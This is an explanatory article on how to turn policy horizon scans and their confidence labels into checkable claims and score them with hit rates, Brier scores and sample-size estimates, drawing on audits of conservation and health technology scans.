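# How accurate are policy horizon scans and confidence ratings about technology

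## What horizon scans and confidence ratings are

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. The people who do it read widely, consult experts and usually publish their findings as a list of issues. Governments and public bodies use these lists to decide what to study, fund or regulate. Some authors also rate each item by how probable it is ("likely") or how sure they are of it ("high confidence").

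Official definitions of horizon scanning differ mainly in the period they cover. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) gives the European Commission's definition as a "systematic outlook to detect early signs of potentially important developments" over a short, medium or long period. The signs may be trends, persistent problems, threats or "wild cards" (improbable events with large effects). British officials use the name for work that looks beyond the current parliamentary term, according to the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*. Scanners in both traditions look for "weak signals", which are small or surprising pieces of news that seem like background noise until someone connects them with other information.

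Scanning is one part of foresight, the wider work of debating several possible futures and deciding what to do about them. Cuhls insists that foresight is not prediction, and the European Environment Agency tells policymakers that foresight methods are not meant to forecast. Practitioners can therefore fairly object when someone grades a scan as a forecast. But many scans contain dates, likelihoods and flat statements about what will happen, and readers plan around them, so it is reasonable to test those statements for accuracy.

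### Who makes them

A foresight unit is a team in or near government that produces horizon scans, scenarios and similar work. Britain's unit is part of the Government Office for Science, which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The unit trains civil servants, publishes trend data and technology assessments, and maintains a toolkit of methods for other departments. Policy Horizons Canada, a federal organisation, does similar work.

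Health agencies scan for the narrower purpose of spotting new medicines early enough to prepare rules, expertise and budgets. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) looks three to ten years ahead. *Horizon scanning at EMA* (Dias Correia, Cordo' and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff screen scientific papers, funding calls and official reports every day, and how the agency consults experts once a year to choose topics for closer study. The agency's report on Alzheimer's disease led to a proposal to revise the guideline on clinical research into treatments for it.

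In England, the Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University looks less far ahead, for medicines about three to five years from approval or launch. It sends briefings on them to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends which treatments the health service should fund. Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, counted 693 such topics between April 2017 and October 2021. The centre aimed to send each briefing 17 to 20 months before the expected approval, so every item came with a rough date. By November 2021, 137 of the topics had dropped out of NICE's process, most often because a company had withdrawn its application for approval or chosen not to submit evidence. The companies made many of these decisions after the briefing had gone out, too late for the scanners to take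 them into account.

Conservation scientists have run a yearly scan of threats and opportunities for wildlife around the world since 2009. Think tanks and specialist publications produce annual lists of predictions, which resemble horizon scans. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, issues one on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The website Tech Policy Press collected predictions from invited specialists in *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*. These lists seldom involve the elaborate procedure of a formal scan, yet they make bolder claims about what will happen.

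### From signals to a published list

Khan and colleagues describe the usual steps in health scanning as identifying signals, filtering them, ranking them, assessing those that remain and publishing the results. *Models of integrated care for older people with frailty* explains that EuroScan, an international network of health scanning bodies, also includes updating the information afterwards. Other fields use much the same steps under different names.

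The conservation scan shows the steps in detail, because its organisers publish their numbers. The latest edition, *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, brought together 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers. Each canvassed colleagues and contacts, then put forward two to five little-known issues that might affect wildlife in the next five to ten years. The group consulted about 700 people in all and produced 96 issues. The organisers set aside six about current funding cuts and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.

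Every participant then privately scored all 88 issues from 1 to 1,000 on novelty and potential impact. Because people tire towards the end of a long list, the organisers handed out three versions in different orders. They then converted the scores to ranks. They marked an issue as too well known if more than 55% of participants had already heard of it, although participants could argue for keeping it. Thirty-five issues went forward to a workshop in September 2025. Before the workshop, each participant looked into four or five issues that someone else had submitted. The group debated each issue, everyone scored it again, and the 15 with the best median ranks became the published list. This is a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts make private judgements in rounds and see or discuss each other's reasoning between rounds.

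The 2026 list includes the plastic cables that fibre-optic drones leave behind on battlefields, and the possibility that appetite-suppressing drugs will reduce demand for farmland. The panel scored issues on novelty and impact, so a development that was nearly certain but already famous would have scored badly. Sutherland and colleagues say they left out the recent cuts to research funding because the cuts were already happening and widely known. The 15 issues were therefore not chosen as the 15 most likely developments, or even the 15 most important.

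Few scans are this open about their filtering. In *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026) drew up what they believe is the first reporting checklist for health technology scans and tried it on 17 of the Innovation Observatory's own reports. All 17 stated which technologies were eligible, but the reports scored 46% for describing how the scanners chose among the signals and 38% for giving the search strategy. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell what the scanners considered and rejected, which makes it harder to work out later what they missed.

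### Four kinds of statement

Such reports mix statements that look alike but commit their authors to very different things. The invented examples below are all about delivery drones.

| Kind of statement | Invented example |
|---|---|
| This issue deserves attention | "City governments should watch the growth of noise from delivery drones." |
| This will happen | "Cities will restrict delivery drones." |
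| This will happen by year Y | "At least one EU capital will ban night flights by delivery drones by the end of 2029." |
| This has probability p | "There is a 30% chance that at least one EU capital will ban night flights by delivery drones by the end of 2029." |

A call for attention can be good advice even if the feared event never happens, and it may help prevent the event. In 2016 the conservation panel warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice retreated. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 now bars such fishing for at least 16 years. Counting the warning as a failed prediction would penalize the panel for a good outcome. But nobody can show that the scan contributed to the agreement, and Sutherland and colleagues say they cannot establish this kind of influence.

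The forecast "Cities will restrict delivery drones" can never fail because it has no date. If no city has acted by 2035, the forecaster can still say that restrictions are coming. The forecast is also too easy to fulfil, since one town closing a single park to drones might count.

A prediction can be checked if it gives a year and a definite event. A year is little use without the event. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a contributor predicts that "model welfare", the idea that AI models might become conscious and so have a moral claim on people, will be to 2026 what artificial general intelligence was to 2025. The prediction gives a year but no definite event, so two fair-minded readers could disagree at the end of 2026 about whether it came true.

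Readers can use a probability to judge how much to rely on a claim, but a single outcome can hardly prove the probability wrong. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an EU capital will ban night flights and one does, that doesn't show the forecaster was wrong, because events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. Judging the forecaster takes many forecasts and a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

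A single publication can contain several of these kinds. For Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon*, staff described 35 possible disruptions in the present tense, as if they had already happened. They then surveyed about 500 officials, stakeholders and foresight specialists on how likely each one was, how much impact it would have and when it could occur. The descriptions are scenarios, meant to draw attention, while the survey answers are closer to forecasts. News coverage can easily obscure this difference. KION, a California news station, listed the top ten with a number of years after each, including "Artificial intelligence runs wild – six years". A reader who sees only that line will probably take it for a dated prediction. But the six years came from a question about when the disruption could occur, which is a weaker claim than that it will, and "runs wild" doesn't describe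 an event anyone could check.

### Likelihood labels and confidence ratings

A likelihood label is a word for how probable an event is, as in "a national ban on delivery drones is unlikely before 2030". A confidence rating properly describes how well founded a judgement is, as in "we make this judgement with low confidence, because it rests on one interview". Confidence can be high even when the event is not highly likely, as when someone has excellent evidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads.

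Many authors nevertheless use "confidence" to mean likelihood. Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026) rate their "Confidence" in each prediction as High, Moderate or Low in *State of AI Governance, 2025*, the Takshashila Institution's annual report. They explain in a footnote that the rating reflects how likely they believe the prediction is to prove accurate. Health researchers keep closer to the proper sense. In their checklist, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues ask scanners to rate their confidence in the body of evidence behind each outcome, where the technology is mature enough. None of the 17 reports they examined contained such a rating, though they note that very early technologies often have too little data to support one.

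### Hits, false alarms, misses and base rates

Suppose an institute lists ten technology bills that it expects a parliament to pass by the end of 2028. Parliament passes six of them, which are called hits. The other four are false alarms, because they were on the list but did not pass in time. Parliament also passes three important technology bills that the institute did not list, and these are misses.

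Whether six out of ten is a good score depends on the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. If this parliament normally passes 60% of such bills, someone who picked ten at random could expect six hits. If it normally passes 10%, six hits would be remarkable.

Misses are the hardest of these to count because the scan doesn't record them. Someone has to draw up a separate list of what turned out to matter, preferably without looking at the scan first. The length of the scan affects both misses and false alarms. An institute that lists a hundred bills will miss very little but raise many false alarms, while a panel that publishes 15 issues out of 88 accepts the risk of misses to keep its readers' attention. Which error is worse depends on how the scan is used. A health service may accept several needless briefings to avoid one expensive surprise, but a company that rewrites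 its products for every law on a list will want far fewer false alarms.

How far to trust a list of coming developments depends on whether the listed developments happen, and whether those with stronger labels happen more often than those with weaker ones. A list can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If nine out of ten developments happen, but the "likely" ones happen no more often than the "unlikely" ones, the list is informative but its labels don't help readers judge which developments are more likely.

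The accuracy of AI policy predictions and their confidence ratings matters to people who use them to plan. The rules can change within a year. Goswami and colleagues recount that in 2025 the Trump administration revoked an order requiring disclosures about the largest AI models, and that a proposal to simplify the European Union's AI Act came forward while parts of the Act had yet to take effect. Companies and officials have to commit staff and money before they know how such changes will turn out, and they can use labelled predictions as a cheap guide. Goswami and colleagues label nine of their 15 predictions for 2026 "High". A compliance officer who has time to prepare for just a few of the 15 benefits from the label only if "High" predictions come true more often than the rest.

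## How to turn a scan into checkable claims and score them

Many foresight practitioners object to having their work graded for accuracy. They are partly right, and their reasons affect which statements in a scan an auditor can fairly score.

### Whether accuracy is a fair test

Foresight teams often want to widen the range of futures that officials consider. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science contrasts this work with forecasting. Forecasting models project past trends forward on the assumption that the system behind them will stay the same, so they become less reliable over longer periods. Futures work considers changes in the system itself, and the office advises workshop leaders to look beyond what seems likely. In one of the toolkit's standard exercises, a team writes four scenarios. If the four are incompatible, at most one can come true, so a grader who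 counted hits would fail at least three, however good the team was.

Clients often ask futurists how well their past forecasts have fared. Hines (2016), in *Let's Talk about Success*, calls this a conundrum because answering encourages clients to expect a single prediction. He cites the foresight researcher van der Duin, who calls this the "retrospectivity trap" and thinks that checking old studies for accuracy harms the profession. A team that expects to be graded on how many of its forecasts come true has a reason to list safe developments that its readers already know about.

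Warnings can also change the events they concern. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of intelligence warnings, quotes an earlier author's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", since a good warning gives people time to avert the threat. The agreement on Arctic fishing may be an example.

Gardner, Barela and Bontoux (2024) prefer to measure a scan's effect on its users. In *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight*, a guide for the Association of Professional Futurists, they write that foresight "cannot predict the future nor reduce uncertainty". They relay measures such as whether officials regularly use foresight findings as evidence, whether departments start to examine new issues, and how much confidence people express in the material. According to Hines, futurists most commonly judge their success by whether clients invite them back. He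 adds that some treat not being invited back as the sign of success, because a futurist who properly challenges a client's assumptions will make the client too uncomfortable to repeat the experience.

None of these measures shows whether a list is sound, because officials can use a list, and express great confidence in it, even if nothing on it ever happens. A published list also reflects judgements about which possibilities deserve attention. Cuhls describes horizon scanning as a way to evaluate the importance of "things to come", and found that some organisations use it as an early warning system. A panel that publishes 15 issues and drops 73 is telling readers that the 15 deserve more of their time. It must think those issues are more likely than the rest, would matter more, or both. Impact can't be the only criterion, because every list would then begin with unlikely catastrophes such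 as asteroid strikes.

Some practitioners accept part of this reply. Hines admits that refusing to discuss past accuracy "suggests defensiveness", and he recommends pointing clients to the occasions when futurists published best guesses and checked them. The consultancy Firetail reviewed two of its own scans after ten years. Its report, *Looking back from the horizon*, explains that foresight is otherwise "a trade with no feedback", in which people can practise for many years without learning whether they are any good. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, from the American think tank fp21, reports little evidence that foresight methods work and blames the field for showing no interest in testing them. fp21 sees this as a reason to do more research rather than give up. It adds that accuracy is not enough to improve policy, since policymakers often ignore predictions.

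A project can combine scenarios with forecasting questions. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper from the research institute RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman observe that scenarios let policymakers rehearse difficult choices but don't show which future is more likely. Forecasting questions produce probabilities, but only on narrow points. The authors therefore use scenarios to generate the questions. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) likewise advise intelligence analysts to use forecasting to complement scenario planning, not replace it.

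A fair audit can leave scenarios out of the hit count and score the claims about what will happen. Calls for attention should be judged by whether the danger was likely enough to justify preparing for it.

### When an unlikely item is worth listing

Suppose a city could spend €1 million to prepare for a disruption that would otherwise cost it €20 million, and suppose the preparation would prevent the whole loss. If the probability of the disruption is p, preparing saves €20 million × p on average. The city gains on average whenever that exceeds €1 million, which gives a simple rule:

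Prepare if p > cost of preparing ÷ avoidable loss

Here the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Only the avoidable part of the loss counts, so if preparing would prevent just half of the damage, the avoidable loss falls to €10 million and the threshold rises to 10%.

A list can pass this test even if most of its items never happen. If the city faces 100 such disruptions, each with a 10% chance, preparing for all of them costs €100 million and prevents about ten losses, worth €200 million. About 90 of the preparations are unnecessary, yet the city is €100 million better off. If the true chance were 2%, the city would still spend €100 million but prevent only about two losses, worth €40 million, and end up €60 million worse off.

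A warning list shouldn't aim for a high hit rate, but it still matters a great deal whether one item in ten happens or one in fifty. Readers can find that out only if somebody counts the items that happened.

The threshold also depends on what the reader does with the item. If asking an official to follow a topic costs €100,000 and is enough to avoid the same €20 million loss, the threshold is 0.5%. An item can therefore belong on a list at a much lower probability than would justify giving it a budget. Readers with different costs will have different thresholds, which is a good reason for authors to publish a probability and let each reader decide.

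Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* how critics blame intelligence agencies for both false alarms and misses, and they want accuracy measures that separate probability from value judgements. An analyst who believes an attack has a 3% chance but writes 10% because the attack would be terrible has mixed the two. A reader who then compares the 10% with a threshold based on the damage will count the damage twice.

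The rule treats a €20 million loss as exactly 20 times as bad as a €1 million loss. If a €20 million loss would bankrupt an organisation, the organisation may sensibly prepare even when the probability is only 2%, for the same reason that people insure their houses. The rule is also hard to apply to the many policy risks that have no agreed monetary value.

### Extracting the claims

An audit starts with a complete list of the scan's statements about the future. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reviewed reports that a Canadian intelligence unit produced from March 2005 to December 2011. They coded each judgement as a forecast or not, because some judgements only explain the present. Including every forecast prevents the auditor from picking only the memorable ones, which are likely to be notable successes or failures.

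Some sentences contain more than one claim. One forecast in the Canadian reports was that distrust between a country and a group was almost certain to prevent their relationship from growing into a stronger alliance. An auditor can check whether a stronger alliance formed, but if none did, that doesn't prove distrust was the reason. The auditor should split such a sentence and score only the outcome.

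Hindsight can distort the extraction of claims. Firetail's 2015 scan flagged early signals without making forecasts about them, so a decade later the firm had to reconstruct the path that the report had implied for each one. The firm acknowledges this, and that it judged the outcomes itself, qualitatively. But someone who knows what happened will easily read a vague sentence as having predicted it. The best time to extract claims is the day the scan is published. With an older scan, the auditor should finish the list of claims and the grading rules before looking up any outcomes, although they will already know about major events such as the pandemic.

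Other claims are already settled when the scan comes out. If a parliament voted last year that a law would take effect in August, an author deserves very little credit for predicting in January that it will. The opposite mistake is to treat an event as possible when it has already been ruled out. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions, and reports that models without access to web research would produce questions such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025, when the operator had already moved it to 2026. An auditor can guard against both errors by noting how each matter stood on the day of publication. Items that were already almost certain belong in a separate tally, since they would raise any author's score.

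### Fixing the date and the resolution criteria

Bosse and colleagues use the term "proto-question" for a question whose general meaning is clear but whose wording is too loose for an objective answer. Most statements in horizon scans are of this kind. A checkable version of "Cities will restrict delivery drones" might read:

> By 31 December 2029, at least three EU capitals will have a rule in force that bans delivery drones from flying over homes at night. Temporary trials do not count. Scorers will check the cities' official publications. If an official publication is unavailable, they will accept matching reports in two national newspapers.

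The last sentence matters because missing sources are a common reason for failure. Bosse and colleagues' system turned 14,073 proto-questions into full questions and passed them to further AI agents, which checked for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could find the answer. After this filtering and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 remained, or about one in nine. An expert then checked 100 of these and concluded that three had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had halted the data collection for one. For the other two, the sources named in the criteria had never published the figures.

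Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that about 4% of their questions need to be annulled, which means withdrawn without an answer. The historical rate at Metaculus, where people write and edit the questions, is about 8%. Mandel and Barnes found a higher rate in ordinary report prose, where about 20% of the Canadian forecasts with numerical probabilities had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough. The three figures come from different kinds of material, so they are only a rough guide to how much careful wording helps. But an auditor will not be able to grade every sentence of a think tank's report.

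A precisely worded claim can also miss the point of the original. For example, a claim that a city will ban night drone flights could prove false even if drone noise plagues the city for years. Agachi and colleagues deal with this by breaking each scenario into the forces that drive it, then into signals of those forces, and finally into several questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most useful to the decision. For drone noise, the questions might cover the number of complaints, the number of flights and any new rules. Some of the signals will appear years before the final outcome, which partly answers the objection that foresight takes too long to evaluate.

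The auditor should also publish the number of statements that nobody could turn into checkable claims. Otherwise an author could write one safe prediction and 14 vague ones and receive a perfect score. Vagueness is also a problem for planners. The US National Academies' *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise* (2026) reviewed the methods that the US Army uses to think about the future and found that virtually none gave results precise enough to connect with the Army's science and technology work.

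A warning that might prevent the event it predicts needs a condition. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post, recommends conditional predictions for such cases. The drone scan might predict that if a city sets no noise limit by the end of 2027, it will receive at least 1,000 complaints in 2028. If the city does set a limit, the grader annuls the prediction, and it doesn't count for or against the scan. The scan's author must state the condition in advance, because almost any false alarm can be explained afterwards as a disaster that the warning prevented. The drawback is that each annulled prediction leaves fewer to score.

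### Choosing graders and deciding on partial credit

Authors remember what they meant and tend to grade that instead of what they wrote. Mandel and Barnes had subject experts track the outcomes of the intelligence forecasts. At least two outsiders should grade each item separately, and the auditor should report how often they disagreed. The graders should not see the item's likelihood label or confidence rating, because they may look harder for evidence that the event happened if they know the author was highly confident.

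Grading a scan takes a manageable amount of time. Bosse and colleagues' expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that speed, one person could grade a 15-item scan in a little over three hours.

AI agents can do much of the work of resolving questions. Bosse and colleagues used three agents based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve their own 1,499 questions in January 2026. The three failed to agree on 131 questions, which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then settled. An expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors: two wrong answers and two answers to questions that should have been annulled. The Gemini agents never proposed annulling a question, and they tended to rely on search-page snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Later models are more capable, but an auditor should still check a random sample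 by hand.

A few random grading errors do little harm. If graders mark 5% of correct claims as wrong and 5% of wrong claims as correct, a confidence label that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 77% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time will appear to be right 59% of the time. Generous grading does more harm because it pushes every score upward.

The temptation is strongest when a prediction is partly right. Firetail lists several ways this happened to its own signals, such as predicting the right trend but the wrong pace, the right direction but the wrong scale, or the right change but the wrong people affected. Suppose that of 20 items, eight happen as described, six happen in part and six don't happen. The success rate is 40% if partial hits count for nothing, 55% if they count for half and 70% if they count in full. Grading rules have similarly changed the apparent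 accuracy of one set of military technology forecasts.

All three rules are defensible, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the results and publish the scores under the others too. Mandel and Barnes left ambiguous cases out of their main analysis. To test whether this mattered, they counted a partial non-occurrence as 0.25, an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a partial occurrence as 0.75. The average Brier score rose only from 0.074 to 0.090, so their conclusion didn't depend on the exclusions.

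If a partial outcome counts as 0.5, a forecaster who said 50% receives a perfect Brier score of zero, while one who said 90% receives 0.16. Frequent use of half marks therefore rewards forecasts near 50%.

Ikani offers a more detailed scale for warnings, with five steps from full success to complete failure. A near success is nearly comprehensive and contains only minor inaccuracies, whereas a significant failure is incomplete, inaccurate or vague. Ikani rates the analysis, how well the warning reached decision-makers and how they received it separately, because an accurate warning can still fail to prevent the event. For example, Ikani counts the American warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a success, even though the invasion went ahead. An accuracy audit should use only the rating for analysis, so that it doesn't penalize authors for their readers' decisions.

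### Searching for misses

Firetail's review of its 2015 scan on the chemical sciences revisits six of the signals from the original report, so it can't reveal developments the report missed.

To count misses, an auditor needs a separate list of important events, which should come from a source chosen in advance. For a scan of technology law, the list might be every technology bill that parliament passed during the period. For a health scan, it might be every new medicine above a certain cost. Such a rule is cruder than asking experts which events were important, but the experts' answers may depend on what they remember from the scan.

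The search for developments a scan missed is unreliable if the auditor sets the threshold for importance after seeing the results. A low threshold gives even an excellent scan hundreds of misses, while a very high one leaves only a few famous events, which most scans mention somewhere.

If the organisers have kept their long list, the auditor can check whether each missed event was among the rejected candidates. If it was, the scanners noticed the signal but misjudged it, whereas its absence suggests that their sources or contacts were too narrow, which calls for a different remedy.

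### Calculating the scores

With hits, false alarms and misses in hand, an auditor can calculate two simple shares:

Share of listed items that happened = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Share of events that appeared on the list = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

The institute that listed ten bills had six hits, four false alarms and three misses. Six of its ten listed bills were hits (60%), and it listed six of the nine bills it should have included (67%). A reader needs both percentages because an author can raise the first by listing only safe items and the second by listing everything. Neither requires probabilities, so both can be used to score plain lists.

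The Brier score uses the probabilities. For N forecasts, with f as the stated probability and o as the outcome (1 or 0):

Brier score = sum of (f − o)² ÷ N

Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their lowest average score by stating what they really believe. If someone correctly believes an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25.

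Suppose that a think tank makes 20 predictions, ten at 90% and ten at 60%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36 = 2.60 |

The total is 5.10, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.255. On its own that number is hard to interpret. Mandel and Barnes use a standard formula that splits it into three parts:

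Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance measures how uncertain the events were. It equals b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of forecast events that happened. Twelve of the 20 events happened, so b is 0.6 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. The forecaster can't control the variance, which is largest when half of the events happen. Someone who stated the base rate every time would get a score equal to the variance.

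Discrimination measures how far the share of forecast events that happened in each group is from the base rate. The auditor squares each group's gap, then averages the squares over all the forecasts. Here the gaps are 0.7 − 0.6 and 0.5 − 0.6. Both squares are 0.01, so discrimination is 0.010. Higher discrimination is better, which is why the formula subtracts it.

Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probability and the share that happened. The think tank said 90% when 70% happened, and 60% when 50% happened. The squares are 0.04 and 0.01, and their average over the 20 forecasts is 0.025. Putting the parts together gives

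0.255 = 0.240 − 0.010 + 0.025

The think tank scored worse than a forecaster who said 60% for all 20 events (0.240), and slightly worse than one who said 50% for all of them (0.250). Its labels still contained some information, because the events it rated 90% happened more often than those it rated 60%. If it had said 70% and 50% instead, its calibration error would have been zero and its score would have been 0.230. A reader who knew about the overconfidence could have made this correction and beaten the base rate.

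Comparing the think tank with a constant 60% is a little unfair, because nobody knows the base rate of a set of forecasts in advance. An auditor can use the rate from an earlier period instead. Bosse and colleagues note that about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes", and 29% of their own questions did. Someone who answered "no" to all of these questions would have been right about 70% of the time, so an author who reports being right that often may have shown no skill.

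To calculate a Brier score, an auditor needs to convert labels such as "High" and "Moderate" into numbers. If the authors have published a scale, the auditor should use it. Otherwise the auditor has to choose numbers before grading and then check whether other reasonable choices change the result. About 16% of the Canadian forecasts contained words such as "could" or "might" with no number attached. Mandel and Barnes excluded them at first, then treated them as 50% in a separate check. An auditor who would rather not invent numbers can report how often the items under each label happened, which tests discrimination but not calibration.

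### How many items an audit needs

Only seven of the think tank's ten forecasts at 90% came true. This suggests overconfidence but doesn't establish it, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten such forecasts will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

Comparing two labels takes far more items than most people expect. Suppose that "High" predictions really come true 80% of the time and "Moderate" ones 60% of the time. With ten of each, the "Moderate" group will do at least as well as the "High" group in about 22% of audits, purely by chance. The number needed to detect such a gap reliably is roughly

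n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

for each label, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance: if the labels were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test would detect the real gap in four audits out of five. With 80% and 60%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 items under each label.

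That makes 160 items, or around 35 hours of work at 13 minutes each. Smaller gaps need much larger samples. Bosse and colleagues warn that it takes many questions to tell a 70% forecast from a 60% one, and the same formula gives about 350 items under each label for that gap.

Few annual lists come close to 80 predictions in each rating group. The Takshashila Institution's report on AI governance rated nine of its 15 predictions for 2026 "High" and the other six lower. At that rate, collecting 80 "High" predictions would take about nine editions, and collecting 80 lower-rated ones would take more than 13. Auditors can pool several years or publishers, as long as the labels meant much the same thing throughout.

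Even 160 items may provide less information than the formula implies, because it assumes that outcomes are independent, and policy outcomes often are not. If one election determines whether five bills pass, the five predictions about them provide little more information than one. The auditor should group such items and report how many separate events the total covers.

A small audit can still reveal a very inaccurate label. If "High" is supposed to mean 80% and only three of nine such predictions come true, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a result that bad would occur only about three times in a thousand if the label were accurate. Seven out of nine, however, would be consistent with a true success rate of either 80% or 60%.

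## What horizon scans have caught and what they have missed

Very few people have checked what became of the items in old horizon scans. In *Past speculations of future health technologies*, Doos, Packer and colleagues gathered 685 health technologies from 15 forecasting studies published between 1986 and 2010. They sorted the technologies by type and purpose but wrote that the accuracy of the studies "remains to be researched", although many of the forecast dates had already passed. Most existing audits come from conservation and health care.

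### The first global conservation scan, ten years on

The yearly conservation scan grew out of a failure to anticipate the environmental harm from biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union followed with similar measures. Sutherland and Ockendon recall in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that conservationists had not discussed the possible harm, which became apparent only much later. They thought the field could have foreseen the problem if anyone had been looking. In 2009 Sutherland assembled a panel to look for other such problems.

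*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, by Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, listed the panel's 15 topics. ConservationBytes' *Scoping the future threats and solutions to biodiversity conservation* (2009) sorts them into ten threats and five potential solutions. The threats included invasive lionfish, silver particles from consumer products in wastewater, and microplastics, which conservation researchers were paying little attention to at the time. A more speculative threat was that melting ice near the poles would expose dormant volcanoes, whose gases would speed up the melting. The solutions included meat grown in vats, charcoal buried in the soil to store carbon, and moving species to places with a more suitable climate.

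Ten years later, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues followed each topic through the scientific literature and the news media in *Ten years on* (2019). They judged that five topics had had widespread effects, six moderate effects and one low effects, while three had not emerged. The five included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. According to Sutherland and Ockendon, the topics that had not grown in importance included changes in denitrifying bacteria, which convert nitrogen compounds in soil and water into gas. The worry had been that lakes and seas would start to release nitrogen instead of absorbing it.

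The success rate is 33% if only widespread effects count as hits and 73% if moderate effects count too. People who repeat the result tend to prefer the more generous reading. Sutherland and Ockendon write that "almost all" of the issues have increased in importance, which overstates 11 or 12 out of 15. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* mentions the five major issues and the six that grew, but not the other four.

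The grades also reflect attention as well as effects, because the reviewers relied on papers and news stories. Meat grown from animal cells was put on a conservation list because it might reduce the land used for livestock. It had attracted much publicity and investment by the time the review came out in 2019, but no country had approved its sale, so it could hardly have reduced land use. Growth in the number of papers is weak evidence too, since scientific publishing as a whole expanded over the decade.

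Eight of the review's nine authors had also written the original scan, so they knew the topics well but were grading their own work. A grade such as "moderate" leaves plenty of room for judgement. Independent graders might have reached the same results, but nobody has checked.

In their review, Sutherland and colleagues found little evidence across ten years of scans that participants' expertise was related to the topics chosen, which helps to answer the common suspicion that expert panel members nominate their own specialities. They also looked at 12 conservation organisations and found that the proportion working on a topic had risen for nine of the 15 topics and fallen for six. Some of the falls may be sensible responses to topics that came to nothing.

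The reviewers started from the 15 published topics, so their method could not show what the panel had missed or whether it had chosen well. To judge the panel's choices, someone would have to use the same method to grade the candidates it rejected. If a third of those had also had widespread effects, then the panel's scoring and debate worked no better than drawing 15 topics at random from the long list.

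Fifteen topics are also too few for a precise estimate. If five of the 15 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. Sutherland and colleagues published their 17th annual scan in January 2026, and the editions for 2011 to 2016 are now old enough for the same ten-year check. Checking them would be an easy way to improve the estimate, since at 15 topics each they would add 90 items.

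Scanners usually look back informally, in the introduction to the next scan. For example, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that a 2017 scan had listed general-purpose technologies for responding to pandemics, and that many COVID-19 vaccine candidates were built on such technologies. This is an impressive hit, but calculating a success rate would also require reviewing the items that came to nothing.

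Even a well-documented example can be hard to grade. The conservation panel had previously raised the issue of electric pulse trawling, in which boats use electric currents to catch fish. *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019* reports that the European Parliament voted to ban it in January 2018, but that the fishing was continuing much as before. The example would count as a hit if graded on political attention, but not yet if graded on the effect on fish.

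### Checking for misses against someone else's list

A horizon scanner can notice a development and still leave it out. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who writes about emerging technology, included synthetic biology and personal genomics in his list for the coming decade, 2020 Science's *Ten emerging technology trends to watch* (2009), but left out AI. In a comment on dw2blog's *Ten emerging technology trends to watch in the 2010s* (2009), he wrote that he had been tempted to include AI but had kept it "below the line" because he thought it was still a long way from having a major impact. He added that he could easily be wrong. AI advanced rapidly in the 2010s, and by the end of the decade it was in everyday use for speech recognition, image recognition and translation.

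We know about this miss only because Maynard happened to mention it and AI later became so prominent. Counting misses systematically requires a list of important technologies from a source other than the scans.

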